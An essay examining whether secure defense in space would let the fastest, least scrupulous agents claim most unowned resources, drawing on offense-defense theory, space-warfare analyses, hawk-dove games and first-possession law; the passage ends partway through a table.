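# Expansion Without Aggression: Does Secure Defense Favor Whoever Claims Unowned Resources Fastest?

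## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Expansion without aggression is growth by claiming things that nobody holds. A farmer expands this way by fencing empty land, and a plant by dropping seeds on bare ground. A civilization that sent craft to lifeless stars would do the same on a larger scale. Many writers on war and on the long-term future expect peaceful agents to do well wherever holdings are easy to defend. Their reasoning is strong for territory that someone already holds, but much weaker for unclaimed territory, because the outcome there may depend on who arrives first.

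### From cheap defense to a peaceful future

Political scientists who study why states fight speak of a balance between offense and defense. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) calls a situation "defense dominant" when conquest is very difficult. He proposes measuring the balance by either the probability that a determined aggressor could subjugate a state with comparable resources, or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, instead compares the effort needed to defend something with the effort needed to take it, and extends the idea from territory to resources and positions of power. Here, defense dominance means that whoever holds a resource can keep it with much less effort than others would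 need to take it.

Van Evera argues that this condition brings peace in two ways. Would-be aggressors hold back because an attack would probably fail or bring losses too heavy to justify it. States without aggressive aims also behave better, because defensible borders give them less reason to seize a neighbor's high ground or meddle in its politics. Each state then has neighbors "made benign by their own security", so it can relax too. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, which models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, reaches a similar result. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and modest arms are enough to deter it.

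Writers on the far future have applied this reasoning to space. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two mature civilizations, each controlling a galaxy. Millidge concludes that if the defender had prepared, the attacker would probably use more resources than it gained by conquering the other galaxy. Even a paperclip maximizer, a standard hypothetical machine whose only goal is more paperclips, would not attack, because the war would leave it with fewer of them. Wiblin, who retold this analysis for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, concluded that when the defender has the advantage, "violence won't pay".

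Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* develops the idea more carefully. Assadi is concerned with an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A strong defensive advantage could prevent this, since a group that nobody can conquer is free to ignore its competitors. The historical example is the hunter-gatherers of remote islands such as the Andamans. Farmers displaced foragers from arable land on the major continents, but for a long time no farmers had ships that could reach those islands.

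Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asks whether good values can survive competition, and worries most about "locust-like" agents, which value growth and consumption for their own sake. One commenter on the transcript made the same inference as a rough calculation. The commenter put the chance of defense dominance in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that leaving such agents entirely unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This counts the whole 80% as safe, which is right only if locust-like agents have no advantage in claiming unowned resources.

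The argument is that defense takes few resources, so attackers lose more than they gain, so the future belongs to the peaceful. The last step has two problems. First, "peaceful" can suggest more than not attacking. Van Evera's benign neighbor is simply one that does not attack, even if it treats its own people abominably. A paperclip maximizer that stays at home also meets this standard, though it still turns a galaxy into paperclips. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, an essay in favor of defensive technology, asks for defense like democratic Switzerland's, unlike that of feudal lords in their castles. The distinction is needed because a castle wall protects whoever is inside. Second, even if "peaceful" means only "does not attack", peaceful agents may divide the empty territory very unequally.

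### Three ways to gain share

Selection is a change in the mix of agents that occurs because some kinds gain holdings or copies faster than others. It does not require death or fighting. Fitness here means an agent's success in raising its share of all holdings. If an agent has share *p* and its holdings grow at rate *g*, its share changes at the rate *p* × (*g* − *G*), where *G* is the growth rate of total holdings. An agent's holdings can therefore grow every year while its share falls, if *g* is less than *G*.

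There are three ways to gain share:

- **Taking from holders.** One agent displaces another from a site. This is aggression.
- **Making more of what one holds.** The agent works the same land to better effect, so that its holdings, measured by what they yield, grow in place. A comment under the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* summarizes an extreme version: an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and does not trade could gain an ever larger fraction of world output.
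- **Claiming what nobody holds.** The agent adds an empty site to its holdings.

The second and third ways often reinforce each other. *How to make the future better* raises the possibility that a country or company could grab unowned resources in the solar system, then outgrow and dominate others without military action.

Defense dominance closes off only the first way. It probably makes the third, claiming empty sites, more attractive, because a site is worth more to a claimant who expects to keep it. Van Evera argues that moving first brings smaller rewards when defense is strong, but he is writing about surprise attacks. Even writers who expect peace in space treat claiming first differently. Millidge says early civilizations have strong reason to colonize, since latecomers will find it hard to win territory back. Wiblin describes a "cosmic land grab" that would end within a few million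 years and settle who holds what almost permanently.

### The objection in five premises

These observations can be arranged as an argument against the peaceful inference:

1. Taking a held resource costs more than it yields.
2. Much that is valuable is still unclaimed.
3. Whoever claims a resource first keeps it.
4. Agents differ in how fast they claim.
5. What makes an agent fast conflicts with scruple.

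Therefore the least scrupulous agents end up with most.

Premise 1 is defense dominance, which anyone who infers peace from it has already accepted. Premise 2 limits the argument to a settlement phase, when valuable resources are still unclaimed, so the objection does not apply where everything has an owner. In space this phase has hardly begun. Millidge (2026) estimates in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* that between 1 and 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and we know of no civilization that holds any of them, apart from our own small presence in the Milky Way.

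Premise 3 is a claim about first possession, the rule, or the bare fact, that an unowned thing goes to whoever takes it first. It can be false even if premise 1 is true, although it looks like a consequence of premise 1. The commenter who offered the 80% estimate more or less defined defense dominance as the first arrival's ability to keep what it holds with little effort. But Millidge expects short wars where two colonizers reach a galaxy at about the same time, before either has set up defenses. A holder who is safe from attack may also sell or give away what it has, and an authority may decide who gets what before anyone arrives. Forethought's essay discusses two possible ways to distribute star systems: "finders keepers", which would favor whoever had the most power at the moment of early settlement, and an auction, which would favor whoever was richest.

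Premise 4 is hard to deny, since it would be strange if every agent claimed resources at exactly the same pace. It is less clear whether the differences would last. Assadi, drawing on Robin Hanson's model of interstellar colonization, suggests they could compound, so that agents using resources for anything besides copying themselves and claiming more space might gradually lose out to agents that do only those two things.

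Premises 1 to 4 imply only that whoever claims resources fastest wins. This matters to anyone who expected secure defense to preserve the existing balance, but it doesn't imply that the outcome is good or bad, because the fastest claimant might be a tyrant or a charity. The objection's moral force depends entirely on premise 5.

### Two settlers who never fight

A small calculation shows how much follows from the first four premises without the fifth. Two settlers who never attack each other begin with one plot each in a territory of a million plots. The first settler's holdings grow 7.2% a year, doubling every 10 years, and the second's grow 6.5% a year, doubling every 11.

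After *t* years the first settler has 2^(*t*/10) plots and the second has 2^(*t*/11). The land fills when these add up to a million, after about 196 years. By then the first settler has about 774,000 plots (77%) and the second has 226,000 (23%). If neither can gain by attacking, this split lasts, because defense dominance protects the slower settler's share from the faster one and also protects the faster settler's share from any later attempt to even out the holdings.

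The slower settler's holdings have grown from one plot to more than two hundred thousand, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to under a quarter.

The ratio between the two holdings doubles every 110 years, because 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110, so a longer settlement phase produces a more lopsided result. With only a thousand plots, the land fills after about 93 years and the split is 64 to 36. With a billion, it takes about 297 years and the split is 87 to 13. If the doubling times are *a* and *b*, with *a* the shorter, then by the time *N* plots are full the faster settler holds about *N*^(1 − *a*/*b*) times as much as the slower. A wide gap in speed leaves the slower settler with almost nothing. If the second settler needed 20 years to double, they would finish with about a thousand of the million plots.

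The example overstates the faster settler's advantage because it lets every plot contribute to claiming the next, however far it lies from empty land. In space, only sites near the leading edge of a settled region have empty neighbors, and the speed of light limits how fast that edge can move. Millidge's later essay illustrates the smaller advantage this leaves. The volume that probes can reach grows with the cube of their speed, so probes at 90% of the speed of light could reach about 72% of the theoretical maximum, and probes at 99% could reach 97%. The faster probes reach about a third more, which is a large gain but does not compound as the settlers' advantage does.

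### Why the first settler was faster

The arithmetic does not depend on the settlers' characters. We can include character by giving each settler a score for scruple and averaging the scores, weighted by holdings. This average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between scruple and growth rate, a result closely related to the Price equation in biology. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that this covariance is negative. If the faster settler scores 0 and the slower scores 1, the average falls from 0.5 to about 0.23 by the time the land is full. If the scores are reversed, it rises to about 0.77. If speed and scruple are unrelated, holdings still become very unequal, but there is no general tendency for the land to go to less scrupulous settlers.

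So it matters why the first settler doubled in 10 years. A settler who did it with a better plow is merely *fast*, and the slower settler can complain only of bad luck. A *wasteful* settler might burn the timber on each plot to reach the next one a little sooner, and would finish with 774,000 stripped plots. A *reckless* one might save time by never checking whether the wells were safe or whether clearing a hillside would flood the valley. A *cruel* one might work laborers to exhaustion. All four could have the same doubling time, and people who warn that the worst settlers will end up with the frontier tend not to distinguish between them.

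Waste can come from the situation rather than from anyone's values. Carlsmith distinguishes races in which every party burns resources but would prefer that all slow down from cases in which good values carry a built-in handicap. In such a race, a wasteful winner may be no worse a person than the loser, and both have a reason to agree on a slower pace, which an agent that likes burning things would not have.

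Cruelty fits premise 5 less well than one might expect. Carlsmith notes that sadists are "not necessarily competitive". An agent that values suffering for its own sake has to use resources to produce it, which slows its expansion just as spending them on gardens would. Cruelty helps an expander only when it is an efficient means to something else, as with the exhausted laborers. Carlsmith counts this among the dangers, because the most competitive strategy might involve exploitation that a decent agent would refuse to carry out.

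Recklessness gives premise 5 its most direct support, because deliberation takes time and speed matters most in a race for empty sites. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought that a rush to launch space probes could put people who want to reflect more at a disadvantage. But reckless people need not have bad values. They may be kind people who act hastily and would regret the result if they reflected on it. Carlsmith allows that less cautious agents could have an edge even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

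Scruples may also slow expansion less than premise 5 requires. Assadi notes that a group with uncompetitive values could compete hard until it was safe from its rivals, then turn to those values. A scrupulous settler following this plan would put every harvest into new plots for two centuries and then plant the gardens. The plan works only for those willing to give up present consumption for a benefit far in the future, and Assadi is unsure whether people would do this.

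## What secure defense prevents and what it leaves open

Decades before Millidge compared weapons, astronomers were arguing that the future belongs to peaceful civilizations. They were trying to explain how the galaxy could be full of civilizations when none had visited Earth, and some suspected that any civilization able to cross the galaxy would be too gentle to take it over. The economist Hanson (1998) quotes two versions of this idea in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Carl Sagan and William Newman wrote in 1983 that civilizations devoted to aggression do not last long once they have apocalyptic weapons. The survivors have learned to live with others, so the societies that last long enough to colonize the galaxy are "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". Michael Papagiannis argued from scarcity instead, writing in 1984 that the distances between stars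 confine each civilization to finite resources, and that only those that give up material growth survive the resulting crisis. The result is a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

Sagan and Newman infer who settles the galaxy from who survives, without asking whether some survivors settle faster than others. Claiming a lifeless star harms no neighbor, so a peaceful civilization might claim stars as fast as it can. Suppose 1,000 peaceful civilizations survive the dangerous weapons, each with one star. If 999 keep to one star and the other doubles its holdings every 10,000 years, then after 200,000 years it has about a million stars, more than 99.9% of all those claimed, without having attacked anyone. Sagan and Newman also assumed zero population growth, which would keep every survivor's expansion slow, but surviving dangerous weapons does not guarantee that a civilization's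 population stops growing.

Papagiannis has a better answer, because in his account growth itself destroys civilizations. But this works only if travel between stars is too hard for a growing civilization to escape its limits. If ships can make the trip, the civilizations that keep growing find more resources.

Hanson starts instead from colonists with varied values. He assumes premise 3, that the first craft to land at an empty site keeps it, and ignores any differences in how hard sites are to defend against later arrivals. Whether a first arrival could keep its site depends on what an attacker could do.

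### War across 2.5 million light-years

Millidge imagines a civilization in Andromeda attacking one in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. The two are about equally strong, and each can use most of its galaxy's energy and has nothing important left to invent. Nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can use lasers, very fast projectiles or invasion ships.

A laser attack comes without warning because nothing can reach the target before the beam's own light. By combining the output of stars across its galaxy, the attacker could focus about 10^35 watts on a small region, enough to blow Earth apart in roughly a thousandth of a second. Aiming is difficult because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker therefore has to predict 5 million years of movement. It can do this for stars and planets,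 which follow regular orbits, but not for anything that moves at random. If a habitat changes its velocity by one meter per second, then after 5 million years it will be about a thousand times the Earth-Sun distance from where it would otherwise have been. Millidge's prudent defender therefore extracts the hydrogen from its stars, stores it as fuel, and lives in billions of habitats that keep changing course.

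Projectiles can carry sensors and steer toward whatever they find, which solves the aiming problem. But light from the launch outruns them. Millidge estimates that a defender who sees the launch has up to 250,000 years of warning against a projectile traveling at 90% of the speed of light. The figure is nearer 280,000, and it depends heavily on speed, falling to about 25,000 years at 99%. A defender who notices the projectile only at the edge of the galaxy might still have decades or centuries. The defender can stop the projectile without destroying it, by using a laser to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course. Space is so empty that it will then almost certainly hit nothing.

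Invasion ships have to brake when they arrive. Those that brake with engines must carry the fuel to do it, and their exhaust would point at the defender, easily visible for thousands of years. Ships that braked by magnetic drag would glow too. Any force that landed would face the defender's established industry, while its own supplies would be millions of years away. Millidge expects invaders to matter only late in a war, after long bombardment has broken the defenses.

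A civilization that scatters for safety uses its fuel less efficiently than one gathered around its stars, and it thinks more slowly because its parts take longer to exchange messages. A commenter on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* considered this a major argument against defense dominance. If the most efficient structures in space cannot dodge, a civilization must give them up to defend itself, which could be a very large sacrifice. Millidge agrees that defenders give up a lot, but thinks attackers give up much more.

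### Objections from physics

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's essay, lists nine objections. The most damaging concerns the laser. A beam of wavelength λ from an aperture of width *D* spreads, and at distance *L* its spot has a radius of about 1.22 × λ*L*/*D*. Millidge wants to hit a region a few hundred kilometers across using apertures thousands of kilometers wide. But infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a meter, sent through a 3,000-kilometer aperture, would spread into a spot 10 million kilometers in radius at Andromeda's distance. Shrinking that radius to 300 kilometers would require an aperture about 100 million kilometers wide, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The reviewer says the aperture must be at least a thousand times wider than that, which would be right for microwaves. Millidge's apertures are therefore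 far too small, although an array built around a whole star might be large enough.

The reviewer also notes that emitters scattered across a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle, since signals between them would take thousands of years. That rules out quick changes of target, though perhaps not a first strike planned long in advance. Both objections weaken the attacker. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), which considers drawing energy from giant black holes, likewise finds that most weapons cannot deliver the energy in a concentrated enough form.

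Some of the other objections weaken the defender's position. Millidge suggests hiding behind black holes, but the reviewer points out that black holes focus light as well as absorb it. Deflecting projectiles is also harder than it sounds. The reviewer estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile sideways at 25 meters per second would take about 10^20 joules. But at 90% of the speed of light, the same projectile carries about 10^26 joules, so the attacker has still used a million times as much energy. Scattered habitats are also hard to hide, because they give off as much heat as clustered ones. Their visibility matters less because Millidge's defense relies mainly on moving unpredictably, and an attacker millions of light-years away can see a habitat without being able to hit it.

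The reviewer concludes that defense probably does win between galaxies, partly for reasons Millidge missed.

A more serious difficulty is that the two sides may be unequal. Millidge assumes two equal and fully developed civilizations, but the reviewer regards unequal ones as the normal case, and during a settlement phase the two would surely be unequal.

### Holders who are not yet secure

Millidge accepts that a first strike could destroy a young civilization using few resources. Humanity is an extreme case because nearly everything it has is on one planet in a predictable orbit. Wiblin thinks that we could put backups of our civilization into random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years, and that an attack before then is very unlikely because none has come in the past billion years.

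The defender's advantage also shrinks at short range. Between neighboring stars, targeting data is years or centuries old rather than millions of years, and defenders have less warning of incoming projectiles. Millidge thinks defense has only a small advantage there. Much of a settlement phase would take place at this range, because settlers would reach the nearest stars long before another galaxy.

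In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that war between star systems favors whoever strikes first. The attacker accelerates an asteroid or small moon to a good fraction of the speed of light and aims it at an inhabited planet. It can come from any direction, with little warning. Shattering it at the last moment is useless, because the fragments keep coming. The asteroid could even carry lasers to fight off the planet's defenses, and they would only have to protect it until impact. The threat of retaliation would not reliably deter such attacks either, because the victim might not know who attacked. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to the country that made it, but an attacker could use a body stolen from the victim's own outer solar system, or from a third party's.

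Gwern and Millidge disagree less than they seem to. Gwern considers attacks on planets, which Millidge also thinks are nearly indefensible. Gwern concedes that good telescopes and a massive laser would defeat any plausible fleet, and that it is unclear whether a guided asteroid would get through. They differ more over the attacker's motive. Millidge assumes an attacker that wants resources and gives up when the war uses up more than it gains, while Gwern assumes one that fears being hit first and may strike even if it gains no resources.

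Hatred has the same effect. Millidge allows that an attacker with an ideological grudge might keep up a siege indefinitely. Wiblin replies that everyone would see the campaign, which might bring in third parties, and that an attacker who only wanted to stop some practice could probably achieve that with fewer resources by negotiating. Negotiation is less help if the attacker values destruction for its own sake.

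A patient attacker could also send small self-copying probes to hide in the defender's territory, multiply there, and eventually build weapons at close range. Millidge and Wiblin both think a watchful civilization could find and destroy the probes, but Wiblin adds that its monitoring would have to work almost perfectly. Finding the probes would be harder in a half-settled galaxy, where plenty of material is unwatched.

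Finally, some kinds of destruction would benefit nobody. Physicists take seriously the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state. If so, a disturbance might start *vacuum decay*, a change that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who put the chance of defense dominance at about 80% also gave a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause this, relying on reports from well-informed people. *Destroying the universe* is more reassuring. Starting vacuum decay would take less than a kilojoule of energy, but known physics offers no reliable way to arrange it, even with arbitrarily powerful technology. The commenter treated vacuum decay as separate from defense dominance because it gives nobody any resources. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it means that a defense-dominant universe is not necessarily safe.

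### From first arrival to permanent owner

Wiblin expects the universe to become a stable patchwork of civilizations, much more peaceful than the science-fiction picture in which they all live in fear of one another. The initial land grab would fix this pattern in place, so what people do in the next few centuries could matter for billions of years. For Wiblin, whether it would be good for our descendants to claim the galaxy depends on whether they would use it better than whoever might have come along later.

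All this assumes that a settler survives the period between landing and becoming hard to dislodge, which is when Millidge's short early wars would happen. In a close race, a site may therefore go to whoever fortifies it first. That could favor a settler who stops to build defenses over one who rushes on to the next star.

This probably slows the fastest expanders less than one might hope. While similar empty sites remain nearby, even a weakly held site is a poor target, because an empty one is easier to take. An expander can therefore defend its sites lightly at first and strengthen them later. The danger comes when the empty sites run out, and it is greatest for the newest holdings, since the older ones may have had thousands of years to prepare by then.

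William MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that if star systems are secure, whoever receives them at the start can keep them indefinitely. Some owners might trade or give systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. That initial distribution could also happen early. MacAskill estimates that sending small craft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

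Castles and trenches favored defenders only until someone found a way around them, and MacAskill expects lasting security only if defense still has the advantage when there is nothing left to invent. His argument also requires defenders to have a strong advantage at the scale of single stars, where Millidge finds only a small one. The case for permanent ownership is therefore stronger for whole galaxies than for the star systems within them.

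### What a slow community keeps

A community that does not want to race still benefits greatly from security. Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted, or separate powers could agree to avoid them. Strong defense would make both unnecessary by sheltering a community, as the sea once sheltered the foragers of the Andaman Islands.

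In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives the example of countries with different rules about which digital minds people may create. Some might allow minds built purely for economic competition. A country that found this repugnant could forbid it without fear of conquest if its deterrent were good enough. The deterrent would not limit competition among the country's own citizens, but the country could deal with that by law.

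The interviewer asked about groups that spread faster than others. Assadi granted that even if nobody could use violence and every star permanently belonged to whoever grabbed it, there could still be selection for people who "really just want to grab". But Assadi said this obsession with grabbing might not help much if others grew first and planted gardens later.

How much this concession matters depends on what security is meant to achieve. Keeping its territory may be enough for a community that wants to live in its own way, even as that territory becomes a smaller share of the universe. It is not enough for someone who hopes that most of the universe will go to good ends, because that requires a large share. The Andamanese kept their islands and their way of life for thousands of years, but that way of life had no influence on what happened to the continents.

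A well-defended community that doesn't expand may not stay safe forever. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* discusses friendly AI systems that work for police forces, armies or governments. These institutions might lack the mandate or the wish to settle space, and a hostile rival that did mobilize the unclaimed resources could then overwhelm them. The same risk applies more generally because a defensive advantage is a ratio. If attacking takes 100 times as many resources as defending, a community can hold off a rival with 10 times its resources, but perhaps not one with a million times. Conquest might still waste the rival's resources, which would deter a paperclip maximizer but not a rival acting out of fear or hatred.

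Strong defense also protects people who abuse their power. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if a distant settlement began causing suffering on an enormous scale, nobody could fight a just war to stop it.

### Counting losses from the race

One commenter expected a 20% loss from unchecked locust-like agents because they put defense dominance at 80%. The original comment mentions "exploration dynamics" alongside combat, so its author may have been thinking of the race for territory, but neither number accounts for the possibility that locust-like agents claim territory first.

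To include losses from the race, let *q* be the probability of defense dominance and *R* the fraction of value lost in the race if defense is dominant. If everything is lost when defense is not dominant, as the commenter's arithmetic implies, the expected loss is (1 − *q*) + *qR*. With *q* at 80%, the loss is 20% only if *R* is zero. If locust-like agents claim and waste a quarter of what is valuable, the loss is 40%. If they claim and waste 77%, the share of land the faster settler claimed in the earlier example, the loss is about 82%.

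The comment on Carlsmith's talk suggests that a rush to launch space probes could make *R* substantial. Such a race could also make it harder to set up safeguards everywhere. According to a footnote to the comment, without serious countermeasures the race might destroy about as much value as locust-like agents would. If that loss is another 20 percentage points, *R* is about a quarter.

These are guesses, and the 77% comes from an invented example that makes rapid growth unrealistically easy. But the formula shows that extra confidence in defense can do little to reduce the expected loss if the race itself goes badly. Raising *q* from 80% to 90% cuts the expected loss from 20% to 10% when *R* is zero, but only from 82% to 79% when *R* is 77%. Even if defense were certain to dominate, the expected loss would still be *R*.

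## First possession: why people use the rule and how it causes races

How much value a race destroys depends on how people race. They race only if they expect that whoever claims something first will keep it, and the rule of first possession creates that expectation. According to *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004), first possession has been the main way of establishing ownership in both custom and law. The rule is attractive because it gives each unowned thing one owner with little argument, as long as people agree on what counts as taking it.

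### What counts as taking first

Law students often meet this problem in *Pierson v Post*, which New York's Supreme Court of Judicature decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with hounds across uninhabited ground. He was about to catch it when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, but the Supreme Court reversed. Judge Tompkins held that pursuit alone gives a hunter no right to a wild animal. The hunter must capture it, wound it mortally and keep up the chase, or trap it so that it cannot escape. Tompkins thought hunters would quarrel and sue endlessly if merely seeing or chasing an animal gave them a right to it.

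Judge Livingston dissented, asking who would keep hounds and ride all day if a "saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end. He would have awarded the fox to any pursuer with a "reasonable prospect" of catching it. Tompkins's rule is easier to apply, since anyone can see who has the fox, but it may leave the person who did most of the work with nothing.

Whalers had the same problem with far more at stake. A single whale could sell for over $2,000 in the nineteenth century, when the average American family earned perhaps $600 to $800 a year. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, identifies several rules that would have served whalers badly and finds that they used none of them. If a whale belonged to whichever ship currently held it, crews would wait for others to do the hunting and then pull the carcass away with a stronger line. If it belonged to the ship that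 killed it, crews would have no reason to wound a whale that others would finish, or to recover a carcass that its killers had lost. If it belonged to the first crew to lower a boat, crews would launch too early. Livingston's "reasonable prospect" rule would cause too many disputes.

British whalers off Greenland followed the rule of "fast-fish, loose-fish". A whale belonged to a boat while a line or something else held it to the boat, and if it broke free, anyone could take it. This rule suited the slow, mild right whales they hunted. Sperm whales fought harder and often broke the line. Where sperm whales were most common, Ellickson says, whalers tended to adopt a different rule, "iron holds the whale", which gave the first crew to plant a harpoon the sole right to the whale as long as the crew stayed in fresh pursuit. *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish*, a history of whaling law, disputes this account.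 American whalers had already followed the harpoon rule when hunting bowhead and right whales in the North Atlantic, so they did not invent it for sperm whales. That history weakens the idea that whalers fitted each rule to its prey, though both rules rewarded the hardest part of the hunt.

The choice of test would matter for empty stars too. Tompkins's rule would probably give a star to whoever landed a working craft there, while Livingston's might give it to whoever had a craft well on the way. Livingston's rule would save rivals a wasted journey, but it would also encourage everyone to launch early, as the first-boat rule would have done among whalers.

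### Respect without an enforcer

No government policed the open ocean. Ellickson argues that whalers followed their rules because they were a close-knit group. Their home ports were few and small, and captains who cheated at sea could expect gossip on land. Ships that met at sea often stopped for hours so their officers could visit, trade and pass on letters. Judges usually deferred to whalers' customs when disputes reached court. American whalers sued each other more as their industry declined, which Ellickson takes as a sign that cooperation suffers when people expect their relationships to end.

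Settlers who will never meet again cannot rely on gossip, but they may still respect possession. In 1976, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker showed how with a game in which two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured animal loses *C*. A "dove" makes a show of force but retreats if attacked. When two equally strong hawks meet, each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove gets *V*, and two doves get *V*/2 each on average.

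A third strategy, "bourgeois", is to fight like a hawk for what one already holds and behave like a dove toward what another holds. Suppose each animal is the holder in half of its encounters. Two bourgeois animals never fight, and each gets *V*/2 on average. A hawk in a bourgeois population keeps *V* when it is the holder but has to fight when it is the intruder, so it averages *V*/2 + (*V* − *C*)/4, which is less than *V*/2 whenever *C* is greater than *V*. A dove also does worse than a bourgeois animal, averaging *V*/4. Respect for possession is therefore stable if the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the resource, but intruders hold back only because holders would fight.

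In this simple version, the opposite convention, in which every intruder fights and every holder retreats, is equally stable because nobody gains by behaving differently. Secure defense favors the bourgeois convention. Let *p* be the holder's chance of winning a fight. An intruder who challenges a bourgeois holder expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, which is negative if *C* is greater than *V*(1 − *p*)/*p*. If holders win 90% of fights, *C* need only exceed a ninth of *V*. For the opposite convention to survive, *C* would have to exceed nine times *V*, because otherwise holders would do better by fighting. Defense dominance thus supports premise 3 of the objection, that whoever claims a resource first keeps it.

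The convention works only when both sides know who holds the resource. Two settlers who arrive together may each believe they came first, and then both will fight, as in the short early wars that Millidge expects between colonizers. The convention also fails when the intruder is much stronger. Haddock argued in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) that "mightiest possession" explains far more of history than first possession does. The Normans knew that the Saxons had reached England before them, but conquered it anyway. Haddock considered first possession a civilized form of mightiest possession, because someone has to be strong enough to hold off later arrivals. Secure defense would give holders that strength, so they would not need a king or a court to protect them.

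### How a race brings the claim forward

When ownership is stable and easy to maintain, being first is worth more, and people may use up that value racing to be first. The economist Yoram Barzel analyzed this problem for inventions in 1968, and Haddock applied the analysis to land.

Imagine farmers in the East who could move to an empty plot in the West. Their labor and equipment produce 200 a year in the East. In the West they would produce 200 in some future year *t*, and output there rises by 10 every year, so it is below 200 before year *t* and above 200 afterward. The best time to move is year *t*. But a farmer who waits until then will find the plot taken, because someone else will have accepted a loss of 10 to move a year earlier and secure all the later gains. Foreseeing this, another farmer would move two years early and accept losses of 20 and then 10. At an interest rate of 10%,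 this continues until someone moves ten years early, when the losses before year *t* exactly cancel the gains after it. The plot gets a farmer, but society is no better off than if the land had never existed. Economists call this rent dissipation because racing uses up the rent, which is the income an asset yields beyond the cost of working it.

A more general version, which Lueck and Miceli set out, shows what determines the length of the head start. Suppose a claim costs *I* once, whenever someone makes it. The asset could yield a rent of *R* a year now, and this grows at rate *g*. (This *R* is a yearly income, not the fraction of value lost in a race.) The interest rate is *r*, which must be greater than *g*, since otherwise the asset would be infinitely valuable. The claimant receives rent only after making the claim. A claim in year *t* therefore has a net value, measured in today's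 money, of

*R*·e^(−(*r* − *g*)*t*)/(*r* − *g*) − *I*·e^(−*rt*).

The first term is the value of all the rent from year *t* onward, and the second is the cost of claiming. A claimant with no rivals would wait as long as a year's delay saved more than it cost. Delay saves the interest on the claiming cost, *rI*, and gives up the current rent, *R*·e^(*gt*). The best date is when the two are equal:

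*R*·e^(*gt*) = *rI*.

With many identical rivals, nobody can wait that long. Each would move slightly ahead of the others as long as any profit remained, so someone claims the asset when its net value is zero. Setting the expression above to zero gives

*R*·e^(*gt*) = (*r* − *g*)*I*.

If *R* = 1, *I* = 100, *r* = 5% and *g* = 3%, the best time to claim is about year 54, when the rent reaches 5. A race moves the claim forward to about year 23, when the rent reaches 2. Claiming in year 54 would be worth about 10.3 in today's money, while claiming in year 23 is worth nothing. The winner of the race ties up 100 that could have earned 5 a year elsewhere, and the asset yields less than 5 a year for the next three decades.

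The gap between the two dates is ln(*r*/(*r* − *g*))/*g*, or about 31 years here. Neither the claiming cost nor the initial rent affects it. Faster growth widens the gap. If *g* were 4%, the race would bring the claim forward by about 40 years. The most wasteful races should therefore be for assets that everyone expects to become much more valuable.

As in the races that Carlsmith describes, the waste does not depend on anyone's values. If the claimants are identical, the race uses up everything they could have gained by waiting.

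*The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes claims to a whole stock from claims to part of its flow. Under first possession, a race for a stock wastes effort but leaves the resource intact, while a race for the flow can destroy the resource. Anyone who owned a living bison herd would have had reason to preserve it. But guarding a herd on the open plains cost too much, so hunters could own only the animals they killed, and any animal one hunter spared was available to the next. A star could be claimed as a stock if its first claimant could exclude everyone else. If later arrivals could keep drawing off its fuel, it would be more like the herd.

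### When claimants are unequal

Lueck's main reply to the pessimistic result is that claimants are rarely identical. Suppose one can make the claim for 80 while the nearest rival needs 100, and neither knows the other's costs exactly. The rival will not move before year 23, so the lower-cost claimant has to move only slightly sooner. That is earlier than its best date, about year 46, but the claim keeps slightly more than half of the value it would have had then. If that claimant's cost were 40, year 23 would be its best date anyway, and the race would waste nothing. Lueck and Miceli add that if everyone knows everyone else's costs, there may be no race, because the others can see that they would lose.

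The law can use these differences. Lueck and Miceli find that it tends to grant ownership when claimants differ most, before a wasteful race begins. But rivals can also spend money to catch up with the leader, and if they all succeed, that spending wastes the gains instead. Lueck and Miceli think rivals usually catch up only partly, because some advantages come from talent or luck that money cannot buy.

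Inequality among claimants reduces waste by letting one of them win easily. This suits people who want the asset used well and don't mind who owns it, but is less welcome to those who want the frontier widely divided.

The reason one claimant can move earlier than another also matters. The table starts with the claimant from the main example and changes one thing at a time.

| Claimant | What differs | Earliest date without a loss |
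|---|---|---|
| Careful | Nothing | Year 23 |
| Reckless | Leaves others to bear 20 of the 100 in costs | Year 16 |
| Patient | Discounts the future at 4%, not 5% | Year 0 |
| Optimistic | Expects rent to grow at 4%, not 3% | Year 0 |

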